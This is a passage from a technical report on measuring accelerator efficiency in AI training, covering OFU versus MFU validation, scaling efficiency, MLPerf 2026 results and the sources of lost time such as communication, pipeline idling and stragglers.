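To test OFU under controlled conditions, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, each for five minutes, for every combination of chip and number format. The exact number of FLOP in a matrix multiplication is known, so they could calculate the true utilisation from the running time. They also used a profiler to count the FLOP the chip executed, including padding, and corrected OFU for the difference.

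The table gives the average error in percentage points and the share of tests in which OFU was within 2 points of the true utilisation. TF32 is an NVIDIA format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them with less precision.

| Chip | Format | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected | Within 2 points, uncorrected | Within 2 points, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
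| H100 | 16-bit | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200 | TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
| GB200 | 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
| GB200 | 4-bit | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

The correction nearly eliminates the error on the H100 for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. On the GB200 it makes little difference to the average error except with TF32, and corrected OFU is about 1 point too low.

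The uncorrected columns are the better guide to everyday use, because the correction requires the size of every matrix and a separate profiler run, and OFU is meant to make both unnecessary. Pedersen and colleagues used uncorrected OFU in their tests on real training jobs.

### Tests on training jobs

The broadest test used the 608 H100 jobs mentioned above, which an NVIDIA research group ran over two weeks in August and September 2025. The jobs came from 26 users, and each used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. Every job reported MFU through Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software.

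The correlation between OFU and reported MFU was 0.53, on a scale where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In their abstract, Pedersen and colleagues give a correlation of 0.78 "against 608 production training jobs", but they got that figure only after excluding 82 jobs for which Megatron-LM had miscounted the FLOP, which left 526.

Leaving those jobs out was reasonable, because a wrong MFU can't be used to test OFU. But the researchers found the miscounts by looking at the jobs where the two figures differed most. Jobs with a wrong FLOP count that happened to agree with OFU would have stayed in, which may make the correlation look better than it is. Even without the 82 jobs, OFU and MFU differed by more than 10 points in 16.7% of cases, or about 88 jobs, and the researchers do not explain these.

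Over all 608 jobs, OFU averaged 25.0%, almost the same as reported MFU. The match is partly a coincidence. Miscounting had inflated MFU in the 82 jobs, so OFU must have been higher than MFU on average in the rest, as expected from padding and recomputation. For a single job, the two differed by 6.2 points on average, about a quarter of a typical MFU. The gap was smaller for large jobs, averaging below 5 points in every size group from 768 GPUs upwards, compared with 12 points for jobs on 16 GPUs.

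The other main test covered 711 hours of the run on 6,144 GB200s, which included 174 jobs. The correlation between OFU and MFU was 0.72 for individual readings but 0.98 for job averages, because averaging removes most of the noise. The two also agreed to within 1 point on average. This is a much better result than on the 608 jobs, but all 174 jobs trained the same model. The test shows that OFU can track changes in efficiency within a large run, but it provides less evidence about comparisons between models, which vary in recomputation and matrix sizes.

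### Jobs with the wrong FLOP count

One of the miscounted jobs was the one described above, whose reported MFU fell from 54% to 18% after a correction. It was training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs. The job had seemed among the most efficient in NVIDIA's fleet, but its OFU was only 25.6%.

The model compressed each token's data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, which made the experts' matrices smaller. Megatron-LM's formula calculated the experts' work as if they used all 2,048 numbers, so it counted about three times too many FLOP. OFU had correctly indicated that the job was inefficient, but it was still 7 percentage points above the corrected MFU. Pedersen and colleagues do not explain why the two still differed.

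The second miscount affected models that combine several kinds of layer, including attention, expert and Mamba layers (Mamba is an alternative to attention). The software counted every layer as attention plus an ordinary dense layer. For one such job, it calculated an MFU of 24.5%, while OFU was 15.6%. After engineers corrected the formula, the calculated MFU for later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs was about 18%, and OFU was less than 1 percentage point higher.

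Pedersen and colleagues conclude that OFU is less error-prone than reported MFU. These cases support that conclusion for new model designs, where formulas are most likely to be out of date, but they support it less strongly in general because about 88 jobs remain unexplained. An operator can still learn a lot by collecting both figures, because a large gap between them is a reason to check the FLOP formula, the amount of recomputation and the matrix sizes.

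### Why a chip is idle

A low OFU can indicate a problem without identifying its cause. An NVIDIA robotics lab was training a model on 256 H100s when engineers noticed that OFU was lower than they expected. They profiled part of the run and found that someone had left a debugging setting on in the lab's shared code. Each time the GPUs exchanged data, the setting made the servers' CPUs exchange messages to check the operation while the tensor cores waited. Removing the setting raised OFU by a factor of 2.5.

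The profiler was necessary because different problems can produce the same counter value. As NVIDIA explains, 20% tensor-pipe activity could mean that a fifth of the SMs are running at full capacity, that all of them are running at a fifth of their capacity, or that all of them are running at full capacity for a fifth of the time. SM activity helps distinguish these cases, but it doesn't show which part of the program is responsible. NVIDIA recommends using the counters to find the underused GPU and then a profiler to find the cause.

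Combining several measurements can help narrow down the cause of low efficiency. *Measure MFU and job performance*, a guide from the GPU cluster rental company CoreWeave, suggests that high GPU utilisation with low tensor-pipe activity often means the job is waiting for memory or communication, or is running many operations that do not use the tensor cores. If GPU utilisation and the storage read rate are both low, the GPUs are probably waiting for training data. If efficiency suddenly falls on particular servers and the program hasn't changed, the hardware may be at fault.

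No counter can measure whether the arithmetic was worth doing. NVIDIA's test program keeps an A100's tensor cores active 93% of the time without training a model. A training run can also have a high OFU even if the developer throws away the results. Wongpanich and colleagues also find gaps in utilisation-based metrics in their study of Google's fleet, and propose their goodput measures instead.

### Independent evidence and other chips

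The evidence for OFU comes from NVIDIA, whose employees devised the method and tested it on the company's own GPUs, using MFU figures from its own software for the 608 jobs. They do publish unflattering results, such as the correlation of 0.53 and fleet efficiency below what they consider healthy. But an outside group would need access to many training jobs to repeat the tests.

Outsiders also depend on NVIDIA for the counter values. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way of reading the counters on the H100 and later chips. The counters run continuously, so they do not miss short bursts of activity. But users can't retrieve the raw counts, only the percentages that NVIDIA's software calculates from them.

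Google offers similar figures for its TPUs. Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* lists a "duty cycle", the share of time in which the chip is running a program, which is comparable to GPU utilisation. It also lists TensorCore utilisation, which the library samples for 10 microseconds every second. Over an hour, that adds up to 36 milliseconds of measurement. (A TPU's TensorCore is a larger unit than an NVIDIA tensor core and includes circuits for other kinds of arithmetic.)

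Google's profiler, XProf, has a closer equivalent to OFU. For training jobs, it calculates the utilisation of the TPU's matrix units from hardware counters, according to OpenXLA's *Overview Page*. A newer feature converts thousands of raw counter values into utilisation percentages for individual parts of the chip. In an example from Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026), the connection to the matrix units was 7.3% utilised.

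An operator could build an equivalent of OFU for AMD's GPUs. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes the utilisation of the matrix units and the current and maximum clock speeds. The utilisation counters are off by default, and operators who turn them on have to turn them off before using a separate profiler, because the hardware can't support both at once.

AMD's Omnistat software counts FLOP more directly. Polo, Schulz and Lowery (2026) report in *Omnistat* that AI developers have used the software on up to 68,000 GPUs of Frontier, a US supercomputer, and that it is designed to slow jobs by no more than 1%. A full count requires 16 counters, but each GPU can run only eight at a time. Omnistat therefore runs eight on half of a server's GPUs and the remaining eight on the rest, which gives a reliable total only if both halves do similar work. The counters cover 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit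 arithmetic, so Omnistat would undercount a training run that does much of its work in 8 bits.

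## Scaling efficiency as accelerators are added

MFU and OFU describe how well a job uses the chips it has. An operator deciding whether to add more also needs to know how much faster the job would run. Doubling the chips rarely doubles the speed, because each chip has less work or must exchange data with more of the other chips. Scaling efficiency compares the actual speedup with the ideal one.

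### Strong and weak scaling

Strong scaling keeps the total work the same and divides it among more chips, which in AI training usually means splitting the same batch more ways. Weak scaling keeps the work per chip the same, so the total grows with the cluster, and in AI training this usually means enlarging the batch.

For strong scaling, the formula is:

scaling efficiency = (T₀ / T) / (n / n₀)

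Scaling efficiency is the speed-up, T₀/T, divided by the ideal speed-up, n/n₀, where T₀ is the time the job takes on the smaller cluster of n₀ chips and T is the time it takes on the larger cluster of n chips. Suppose a job takes 20 days on 1,000 chips and 6.25 days on 4,000. The speed-up is 3.2 out of a possible 4, so the scaling efficiency is 80%. The job also uses 25,000 chip-days on the larger cluster, up from 20,000 on the smaller one.

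For weak scaling, the speed-up is the increase in throughput, because the larger cluster does more work in each step. With perfect scaling, a step would take as long as before, so the formula reduces to a ratio of step times:

scaling efficiency = t₀ / t

Suppose 1,000 chips process a batch of 4 million tokens in 10 seconds, and 4,000 chips process a batch of 16 million in 12.5 seconds. Throughput rises by a factor of 3.2, from 400,000 to 1.28 million tokens per second, and the efficiency is 10 / 12.5 = 80%.

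If the model, chips and number format stay the same, scaling efficiency in tokens per second equals the MFU on the larger cluster divided by the MFU on the smaller one. In these examples, where scaling efficiency is 80%, an MFU of 40% on 1,000 chips would fall to 32% on 4,000.

### Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that any part of a program that processors cannot share limits the whole program's speed. If this serial part takes a fraction s of the running time on one chip, Amdahl's law gives:

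speed-up on n chips = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If a fraction s of the running time on one chip is serial, the speed-up from adding chips can never exceed 1/s. When s is 0.1%, 1,000 chips are only about 500 times as fast as one, an efficiency of 50%, and no number of chips could be more than 1,000 times as fast.

John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with larger computers usually take on larger problems. Gustafson's law keeps the running time fixed and lets the shared work grow:

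speed-up on n chips = s + (1 − s) × n

With s at 0.1%, 1,000 chips do 999 times as much work as one chip in the same time, so the efficiency is 99.9%. Amdahl's law fits strong scaling and Gustafson's fits weak scaling. The two are consistent because s means something different in each. Gustafson measured s on the large machine, and a serial part that takes 0.1% of the time on 1,000 chips would take only about 0.0001% on one.

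Both laws assume that the serial part takes the same time regardless of the number of chips. In AI training, exchanging data can take longer as the cluster grows, so efficiency can be lower than either law predicts.

### The choice of baseline

Scaling efficiency depends heavily on the size of the smaller cluster used as the baseline. For example, a hypothetical job that follows Amdahl's law with a serial share of 0.01% would have a scaling efficiency of 55% on 8,192 chips when measured against 8 chips, but 94% when measured against 7,168.

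Both percentages are correct. The first is the speed per chip at full scale as a share of the speed per chip on a single server. The second covers only the last expansion and overstates its benefit. The cluster grew by 14% but became only 8% faster, so the added chips contributed little more than half of what perfect scaling would give.

A badly tuned baseline also raises measured scaling efficiency. If engineers speed up training on the small cluster but not on the large one, scaling efficiency falls even though neither has slowed down.

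### Throughput and learning

Processing tokens faster does not always proportionally reduce the time needed to train a model to a given quality. That time is the number of steps needed multiplied by the time per step, and the number of steps depends on the batch size.

Each example in a batch gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so the model needs fewer steps. The benefit fades around a point called the critical batch size. A common approximation, which OpenAI researchers published in 2018, is:

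steps needed = S × (1 + C / B)

B is the batch size, C is the critical batch size, and S is the number of steps the model would need even with an unlimited batch. When B is far below C, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. When B equals C, the run needs 2S steps, and doubling the batch only reduces this to 1.5S.

Suppose an operator at that point doubles both the number of chips and the batch size, and the step time stays the same. Weak scaling efficiency is then 100%, because the cluster processes twice as many tokens per second. But the run reaches the desired quality only 1.33 times as fast, so its efficiency by that measure is 67%, and it uses 50% more chip-hours to produce an equally good model. Measuring the time to a fixed quality accounts for this waste, which tokens per second misses.

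The main industry benchmark, MLPerf Training, therefore measures how fast a system can train a model "to a target quality metric", according to *Benchmark Suite Results* by MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark. Training settings can greatly affect this time. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the server manufacturer HPE reports training Llama 3.1 405B to the target on a single rack of GB300s in 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the early phase in which the optimiser makes deliberately small updates, reduced the time to 158 minutes, and also reducing the batch size brought it down to 50 minutes.

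The hardware was the same each time, and smaller batches don't normally raise throughput, so most of the gain must have come from needing fewer tokens. HPE entered the two faster runs in MLPerf's open division, which allows more changes to the training settings than the closed division does.

### Tests on up to 2,048 H100s in 2024

Fernandez and colleagues measured both kinds of scaling at Meta, using Llama 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their main tests ran on servers with eight H100s each, connected by a network that gave each server 400 gigabytes per second. They ran every configuration for 60 steps and averaged the results from the last 50.

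In the weak-scaling experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 8 to 2,048 GPUs using only fully sharded data parallelism. Each GPU processed two sequences of 4,096 tokens per step. On small clusters, the GPUs could exchange data while they calculated. The exchanges took longer as the cluster grew, but the calculation per GPU stayed the same, so above 128 GPUs some communication was unavoidably exposed, meaning that it no longer overlapped with calculation.

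As the number of GPUs rose from 128 to 2,048, throughput per GPU fell by 37%. Sixteen times as many GPUs did only about ten times as much work, a scaling efficiency of 63%. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 watts to 620, because GPUs that are waiting for data still draw nearly full power, so each token took about 50% more energy. Gustafson's law with a constant serial share would predict almost no loss of efficiency over this range.

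Much of the loss came from the way the researchers divided the work among the GPUs. When they added tensor parallelism on 2,048 GPUs, throughput rose by 53%, while power draw rose by only 30 watts per GPU. If that gain is relative to the run with the 37% loss, it would restore throughput per GPU to about 96% of its level on 128 GPUs. The 37% figure is therefore better evidence about one method of dividing the work than about H100 clusters in general.

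The strong-scaling test kept the batch at 32 sequences and increased the cluster from 2 servers (16 GPUs) to 32 servers (256 GPUs). MFU fell from 40% to below 15%, even though the researchers used the best division of work they had found for each size. Sixteen times as many GPUs made training less than six times as fast, a scaling efficiency below 38%. In further fixed-batch tests on 512 to 2,048 GPUs, MFU fell by more than 30% for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

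The main strong-scaling test used a batch of only 32 sequences, or about 131,000 tokens, compared with millions of tokens per batch in a normal training run. With 256 GPUs, there was one sequence for every eight GPUs. The result shows what happens when a cluster has too little work to divide among its GPUs. A normal training run on 256 GPUs would give each of them much more to do.

The study also covered only one family of models, none of which was a mixture of experts. It left out hybrid sharding, which divides the parameters within smaller groups of GPUs so that fewer GPUs have to exchange them. A test of 60 steps is too short to provide much evidence about failures.

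Racks now join more than eight GPUs by NVLink, which Fernandez and colleagues expected would reduce exposed communication. They had found that faster chips alone would not reduce it. The best MFU was 60% on A100s but 41% on H100s, because arithmetic speed had more than tripled while NVLink had become only 50% faster. The H100s still did about twice as much useful arithmetic per second.

### MLPerf results in 2026

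MLPerf published two rounds of training results in 2026, v6.0 in June and v6.1 in November. Every run in a given test must reach the same quality, so comparing training times across cluster sizes is closest to strong scaling. But a larger cluster may need a larger batch to keep its chips fully used, and therefore more tokens to reach that quality. Efficiency calculated from training times includes the effect of those extra tokens as well as any loss of throughput.

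The clearest series in v6.0 comes from CoreWeave, a cluster rental company, which trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on three sizes of GB300 cluster. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) lists training times that other companies submitted for two smaller GB300 clusters. The table gives the scaling efficiency calculated from these times.

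| GB300 GPUs | Minutes to target quality | Efficiency from 256 GPUs | Efficiency from 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 33.43 | 100% | – |
| 512 | 17.52 | 95% | – |
| 2,048 (CoreWeave) | 5.54 | 75% | 100% |
| 4,096 (CoreWeave) | 3.09 | 68% | 90% |
| 8,192 (CoreWeave) | 2.02 | 52% | 69% |

With four times as many GPUs, CoreWeave's training was 2.7 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 69%. CoreWeave described this in its statement to MLCommons as "near-linear scaling efficiency", which is generous. The GPU-hours needed to reach the target rose by 46%, from 189 to 276. Efficiency fell from 90% for the first doubling to 76% for the second.

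Amdahl's law does not fully explain the slowdown. It implies that training time is a constant plus a part inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Fitting this to CoreWeave's first two times gives a constant of 0.64 minutes and predicts about 1.87 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, but that run took 2.02 minutes. Longer data exchanges or a larger batch could account for the difference, but three training times are not enough to tell which.

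Other companies' scaling-efficiency percentages can cover quite different increases in GPU count. Cisco reports 76% to 80% for language-model training when it doubled the number of GPUs. CoreWeave's 69% covers two doublings, or an average of 83% for each, which is better than Cisco's result. The models and chips were different, though, so this does not show that CoreWeave has the better network.

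Scaling is worse for a small model, because there is less work to share among the GPUs. Wccftech lists training times for Llama 3.1 8B of 63.5 minutes on 8 GPUs and 4.6 minutes on 512, both labelled GB300. Training was therefore about 13.7 times as fast with 64 times as many GPUs, an efficiency of 21%.

This figure is only approximate because the list does not separate companies and sometimes mixes server designs. For example, its time for 64 "GB200" GPUs matches a CoreWeave result from eight-GPU B200 servers. Going from 32 to 64 GPUs in the same list gives an efficiency of 118%, most likely because the smaller system was less well tuned or had a different design.

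In the November round, NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin racks scaled better, over a smaller range. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the training time for DeepSeek-V3 from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of about 97%. NVIDIA (2026) gives the time on 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs as 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes on the same number of GB300s.

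The largest runs in that round were ten times that size. NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on 10,240 GB300s and recorded the round's fastest time for that model. Microsoft Azure also used 10,240 GPUs, in GB200 systems. The 97% figure does not apply to either run. In June, GB300 clusters were 95% efficient between 256 and 512 GPUs but only 52% efficient by 8,192.

Comparing results from different rounds can also mislead. Dividing June's 33.43 minutes on 256 GB300s by November's 8.03 minutes on 1,024 gives a speed-up of 4.16 with four times as many GPUs, an efficiency of 104%. The software had probably improved between the two rounds. NVIDIA reported in June that three months of software work had raised GB300 throughput on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU, a gain of 27%.

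### Azure's 99.8%

The highest scaling efficiency from the June round is Azure's 99.8%, reported in *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026). Azure trained Llama 3.1 405B to the MLPerf target on 8,192 GB200s in just over seven minutes. In a separate experiment, its engineers measured weak scaling by comparing this configuration with a 7,168-GPU one, keeping the work per GPU the same.

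A step took 1.2734 seconds on the smaller cluster and 1.2712 seconds on the larger one. By the usual formula, the efficiency is 1.2734 / 1.2712 = 100.2%. The published figure of 99.8% inverts this ratio. The larger cluster was very slightly faster, so the experiment showed no loss of efficiency.

But the cluster grew by only 14%, and even a job that scales badly would lose little efficiency over such a small range. In the weak-scaling test by Fernandez and colleagues, throughput per GPU fell by 37% over four doublings, or about 11% per doubling. At that rate, going from 7,168 to 8,192 GPUs would reduce throughput per GPU by only about 2%. Azure's step times varied by no more than 0.05%, so its engineers would have noticed a 2% loss, and its cluster clearly did better than that. Azure's test did not measure how much efficiency the job had already lost by 7,168 GPUs.

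Azure's measurement of communication is more informative. Exchanging data between racks added only about 20 milliseconds of exposed time to each 1.27-second step, or 1.6%. This excludes time spent waiting for data within a rack, where exchanges are hardest to overlap with computation, so it is not the total exposed communication time.

The weak-scaling test also measured only the time per step. Because the work per GPU stayed the same, the batch grew by 14% along with the cluster. Whether the model would reach its target 14% sooner depends on how close the batch already was to the critical batch size.

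### What a run of a few minutes leaves out

The fastest runs in the June round took between 0.4 and 17.1 minutes, depending on the model. At 1.27 seconds per step, Azure's run had time for only about 330 steps. A full training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps and last for weeks or months.

Few failures happen during a run of a few minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that failures stop a cluster's job every three hours on average. A seven-minute run would have a 96% chance of finishing without a failure. A 30-day run would have about 240 failures, and if each erased 20 minutes of progress, the cluster would lose 11% of the month. A short run also has little need to save checkpoints.

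Companies can also prepare the hardware just before a short run. CoreWeave ran the benchmark on the same infrastructure it rents to customers, but first checked the firmware, clock speeds, power limits and temperatures, and looked for failing hardware and weak network links. In a run lasting several months, some of those machines would develop faults.

Short runs can also make scaling look worse than it would in a long run. If a fixed overhead of ten seconds falls within the timed period, it takes up 8% of a two-minute run but a negligible share of a two-month run. Long runs may also be able to use larger batches, since the critical batch size usually rises as a model improves.

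Failures reduce scaling efficiency because a job on twice as many equally reliable chips stops about twice as often. An operator can account for this by multiplying throughput scaling efficiency by the larger cluster's ETTR divided by the smaller cluster's. For example, if throughput scales at 90% and ETTR falls from 95% on the smaller cluster to 90% on the larger one, the combined efficiency is 0.90 × 0.90 / 0.95, or about 85%.

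## What slows down a training step

At an MFU of 40%, a training step takes 2.5 times as long as the required arithmetic would take at peak throughput. The chips spend the extra time exchanging data, waiting for one another, moving numbers in and out of memory, and repeating calculations. Some of these losses grow with the cluster and lower scaling efficiency, while others occur even on a single server.

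### Exchanging gradients

In data parallelism, every copy of the model needs the sum of all the copies' gradients. In a common method, N chips form a ring and divide the gradients into N blocks. They pass partial sums around the ring until each chip holds the finished sum of one block, then pass the finished blocks around until every chip has all of them. In each of these two rounds, a chip receives N − 1 of the N blocks, so the total is:

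numbers received per parameter = 2(N − 1) / N

With two chips, each chip has to receive as much data as its own gradients take up. This rises to 1.75 times as much with eight chips and almost twice as much with thousands, so the volume per chip hardly grows once the cluster is large. Suppose each chip has 10 gigabytes of gradients and a network link of 50 gigabytes per second, which was each GPU's share in the H100 servers that Fernandez and colleagues tested. In a large cluster, the chip has to receive about 20 gigabytes, which takes 0.4 seconds.

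If the gradient exchange starts only after the backward pass, it adds the full 0.4 seconds to the step. Overlapping the two removes most of this delay. With 100 equal layers and a backward pass of 2 seconds, the exchange keeps up with the calculation, and only the first layer's gradients remain to be exchanged at the end, which takes about 0.004 seconds. If the operator spreads the same batch over so many chips that the backward pass takes only 0.3 seconds, the exchange adds at least 0.1 seconds to the step.

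Chips often process their part of the batch in smaller portions, called micro-batches, and add up the gradients locally. They then need to exchange gradients only once per step, but this exchange can overlap only with the backward pass of the last micro-batch.

Large rings also cause delays that do not depend on the volume of data, because each block has to pass through every chip in turn. Fernandez and colleagues found that ordinary gradient exchanges scaled well because NVIDIA's communication library could route them along a tree. The exchanges in fully sharded data parallelism could only use rings, which became slow on many servers. This helps explain why adding tensor parallelism, which shortens the rings, sped up their run on 2,048 GPUs. With tensor-parallel groups of four, for example, each ring has 512 members instead of 2,048.

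Another remedy is to send less data. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's system for training mixture-of-experts models. The system halves the volume by sending gradients as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Rounding errors could build up, so the GPUs still do the additions in 32 bits. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the training error was nearly identical with both formats.

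### Idle time in the pipeline

In pipeline parallelism, the later stages idle at the start of a step and the earlier stages idle at the end. Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and every stage takes one turn per micro-batch. The whole batch takes m + p − 1 turns, but each stage works for only m of them:

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages (p) and 64 micro-batches (m), each stage is idle for 15 of 79 turns, or 19% of the time. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on ByteDance's earlier training system, divides the idle time by the working time instead, which gives (p − 1) / m, or 23%, for the same pipeline.

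Spreading a fixed batch over more pipelines leaves fewer micro-batches for each. Jin and colleagues trained a 352-billion-parameter model with a batch of 720 sequences, using 15-stage pipelines with eight GPUs per stage. On 240 GPUs, two pipelines processed 360 sequences each; on 1,440 GPUs, 12 pipelines processed 60 each. If each sequence was one micro-batch, the formula gives an idle share of 3.7% on the smaller cluster and 18.9% on the larger one. That increase alone would lower MFU from 32.5% to 27.4%. Measured MFU fell to 27.9%, so pipeline idle time could explain the entire decline.

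Engineers can shorten the idle time by giving each chip several small blocks of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large block. With v blocks per chip, the idle time falls to 1/v of what it was. Four blocks would reduce the 19% idle share above to 5.5%. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports that this interleaved schedule can raise throughput by more than 10%. It also requires more communication, because each micro-batch moves between chips v times as often.

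A larger batch also helps. If the batch is four times as large, the pipeline fills and empties a quarter as often for the same number of tokens. But above the critical batch size, the model learns less from each extra token.

### Sending tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts layer needs two exchanges, one to send tokens to their experts and one to return the results. Engineers call these exchanges all-to-all because every chip in the group may have to send different data to every other chip. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 58 such layers and therefore needs 232 exchanges for one forward and one backward pass. If each exchange delivers 200 megabytes to a GPU at 50 gigabytes per second, it takes 4 milliseconds, and all 232 take 0.93 seconds.

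For DeepSeek-V3 with its experts spread over 64 GPUs, these exchanges take 40% to 60% of training time on H100 servers before optimisation. They take around 20% if all 64 GPUs are in the same NVL72, NVIDIA's rack of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink.

Expert exchanges are harder to overlap with computation than gradient exchanges because the experts cannot start until their tokens arrive. NVIDIA's software therefore works on two micro-batches at once, computing for one while it exchanges tokens for the other. On H100s, faster exchange software had reduced the exchanges to 30% to 40% of step time, and working on two micro-batches cut the part that did not overlap with computation to less than 5%.

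While they overlapped with computation, the exchanges occupied 20 of each H100's 132 SMs, and matrix multiplication became about 20% less efficient. The exposed communication time therefore understates how much communication slows the training step.

Uneven routing also makes GPUs wait. If the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, the GPUs with the busiest experts finish last. Developers can add a penalty for uneven routing to the training objective, or cap the number of tokens per expert and drop the excess, which then miss that expert's processing. NVIDIA also describes copying busy experts to underused GPUs. NVIDIA's published training speeds exclude this loss because the tests forced the router to spread tokens evenly. In the test by Tao and colleagues described earlier, throughput fell by 9% when the router was allowed to learn.

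### Waiting for memory

Jin and colleagues ran most of their tests on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink connections. The H800 can do 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second but can move only 3.4 trillion bytes per second to or from its memory, so it can do about 290 FLOP in the time it takes to move one byte. An operation that reads a 16-bit number, changes it and writes it back moves four bytes. That takes as long as about 1,160 FLOP at peak speed, but the operation may need only one or two.

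This is why matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the FLOP in the BERT analysis mentioned earlier but only 61% of the running time. In NVIDIA's more recent measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the time for Llama 3 405B and less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3 have extra work, such as sorting tokens by expert, and their matrix multiplications are smaller. Each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts receives only about 128 tokens at a time, while tensor cores need thousands to approach their peak speed.

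The main remedy is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results stay on the chip. FlashAttention, a widely used method for calculating attention, does about the same arithmetic as a simple implementation but keeps its working data in fast on-chip memory. Fused kernels take more work to write, and engineers may have to rewrite them for each new chip and number format.

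Small operations can also leave a GPU waiting for the server's CPU, which takes several microseconds to launch each kernel. A feature called CUDA Graphs records a sequence of kernels and replays it with a single launch. It requires all matrix sizes to stay the same, which is a problem for experts because the number of tokens they receive keeps changing.

Faster arithmetic does not shorten these waits. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles a GB200's peak throughput, but in NVIDIA's test with DeepSeek-V3 it raised training speed by only 22%, from 857 to 1,048 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

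### Recomputation

Full recomputation adds about a third to the arithmetic and, in mixture-of-experts models, repeats the exchanges of tokens between GPUs. NVIDIA recommends selective recomputation, as in the 2022 test described earlier. For DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, selective recomputation saved 42.4 gigabytes of memory per GPU and added less than 5% to the computation.

Jin and colleagues schedule the recomputation for times when the GPUs would otherwise be waiting for data. In tests with two models on 128 H800s, this reduced the memory for activations by 46% and 57%, while training speed changed by no more than 0.5%.

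Another option is to move activations to the CPU's memory and bring them back for the backward pass. For DeepSeek-V3, this cut memory use from 169 to 151 gigabytes per GPU and slowed training by 1.6%. The freed memory can also make training faster. With Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, moving activations to the CPU let NVIDIA's engineers stop using tensor parallelism and spread the experts over more GPUs, and throughput rose by 15%.

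### Stragglers

Lin and colleagues estimated how much time ByteDance's training jobs lost to stragglers. They analysed 3,079 jobs from January to May 2024. All of the jobs used at least 128 GPUs, and 3.6% used 5,000 or more. A profiler had recorded the start and end times of the main calculations and data exchanges, normally in one of every ten steps.

The researchers then simulated each job without stragglers. They set all calculations of the same type to their average duration and all data transfers of the same type to their median, leaving out time spent waiting for other GPUs. The simulator started each operation as soon as the operations it depended on had finished. To test this method, they slowed one GPU in a small job. At three levels of interference, the job took 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times as long as normal, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

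Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all the GPU-hours in the sample. The worst-affected 1% of jobs wasted at least 45% of their GPU-hours. In the slow jobs, most steps lost a similar amount of time, which suggests persistent causes rather than brief disturbances. The table lists the main causes.

| Cause | How common among slow jobs | Remedy | Gain in one test job | Drawback |
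|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work in the last pipeline stage | main cause in 39.3% | give that stage fewer layers | 9.9% | whole layers are too large for an even division |
| Texts of different lengths | 21.4% affected | redistribute texts among GPUs | 23.9% | some GPUs may need more memory |
| Python pausing to free memory at different times | no estimate | make all processes pause together | 12.6% | pausing too rarely can crash the job |
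| Faulty or misconfigured machines | main cause in 1.7% | find and replace them | no estimate | requires monitoring |

The last pipeline stage has extra work because it also calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. In one test, this took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer. Attention work grows with the square of text length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much of it as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, even though the total token count is the same.

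Faulty machines were rarely the main cause of slow jobs, but they caused the largest slowdowns. The jobs they affected took about three times as long as they would have without stragglers, compared with an average of 1.28 times for slow jobs.

Larger jobs did not clearly lose more time than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues suggest this is partly because engineers watch the largest jobs more closely. The finding is consistent with the earlier calculation that stalls become more likely with more chips, because most of the delays came from uneven work rather than random faults.

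The 10.4% estimate may be too low. The researchers had to discard many records, so the study covers only 56% of the cluster's GPU-hours, and they excluded jobs that had restarted more than 15 times. The simulator also misses a slow GPU that delays its whole tensor-parallel group in every micro-batch. None of the jobs used expert parallelism, so the estimate does not include the uneven loads it can cause.

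### Congestion, data loading and clock speed

Network switches often have several equivalent paths for a transfer and usually pick one with a fixed calculation based on the addresses. This can put two large transfers on the same link while another link is empty. To make collisions less likely and less harmful, Jiang and colleagues made each link from the first layer of switches to the rest of the network twice as fast as a link to a server. They also put servers that exchange a lot of data on the same switches.

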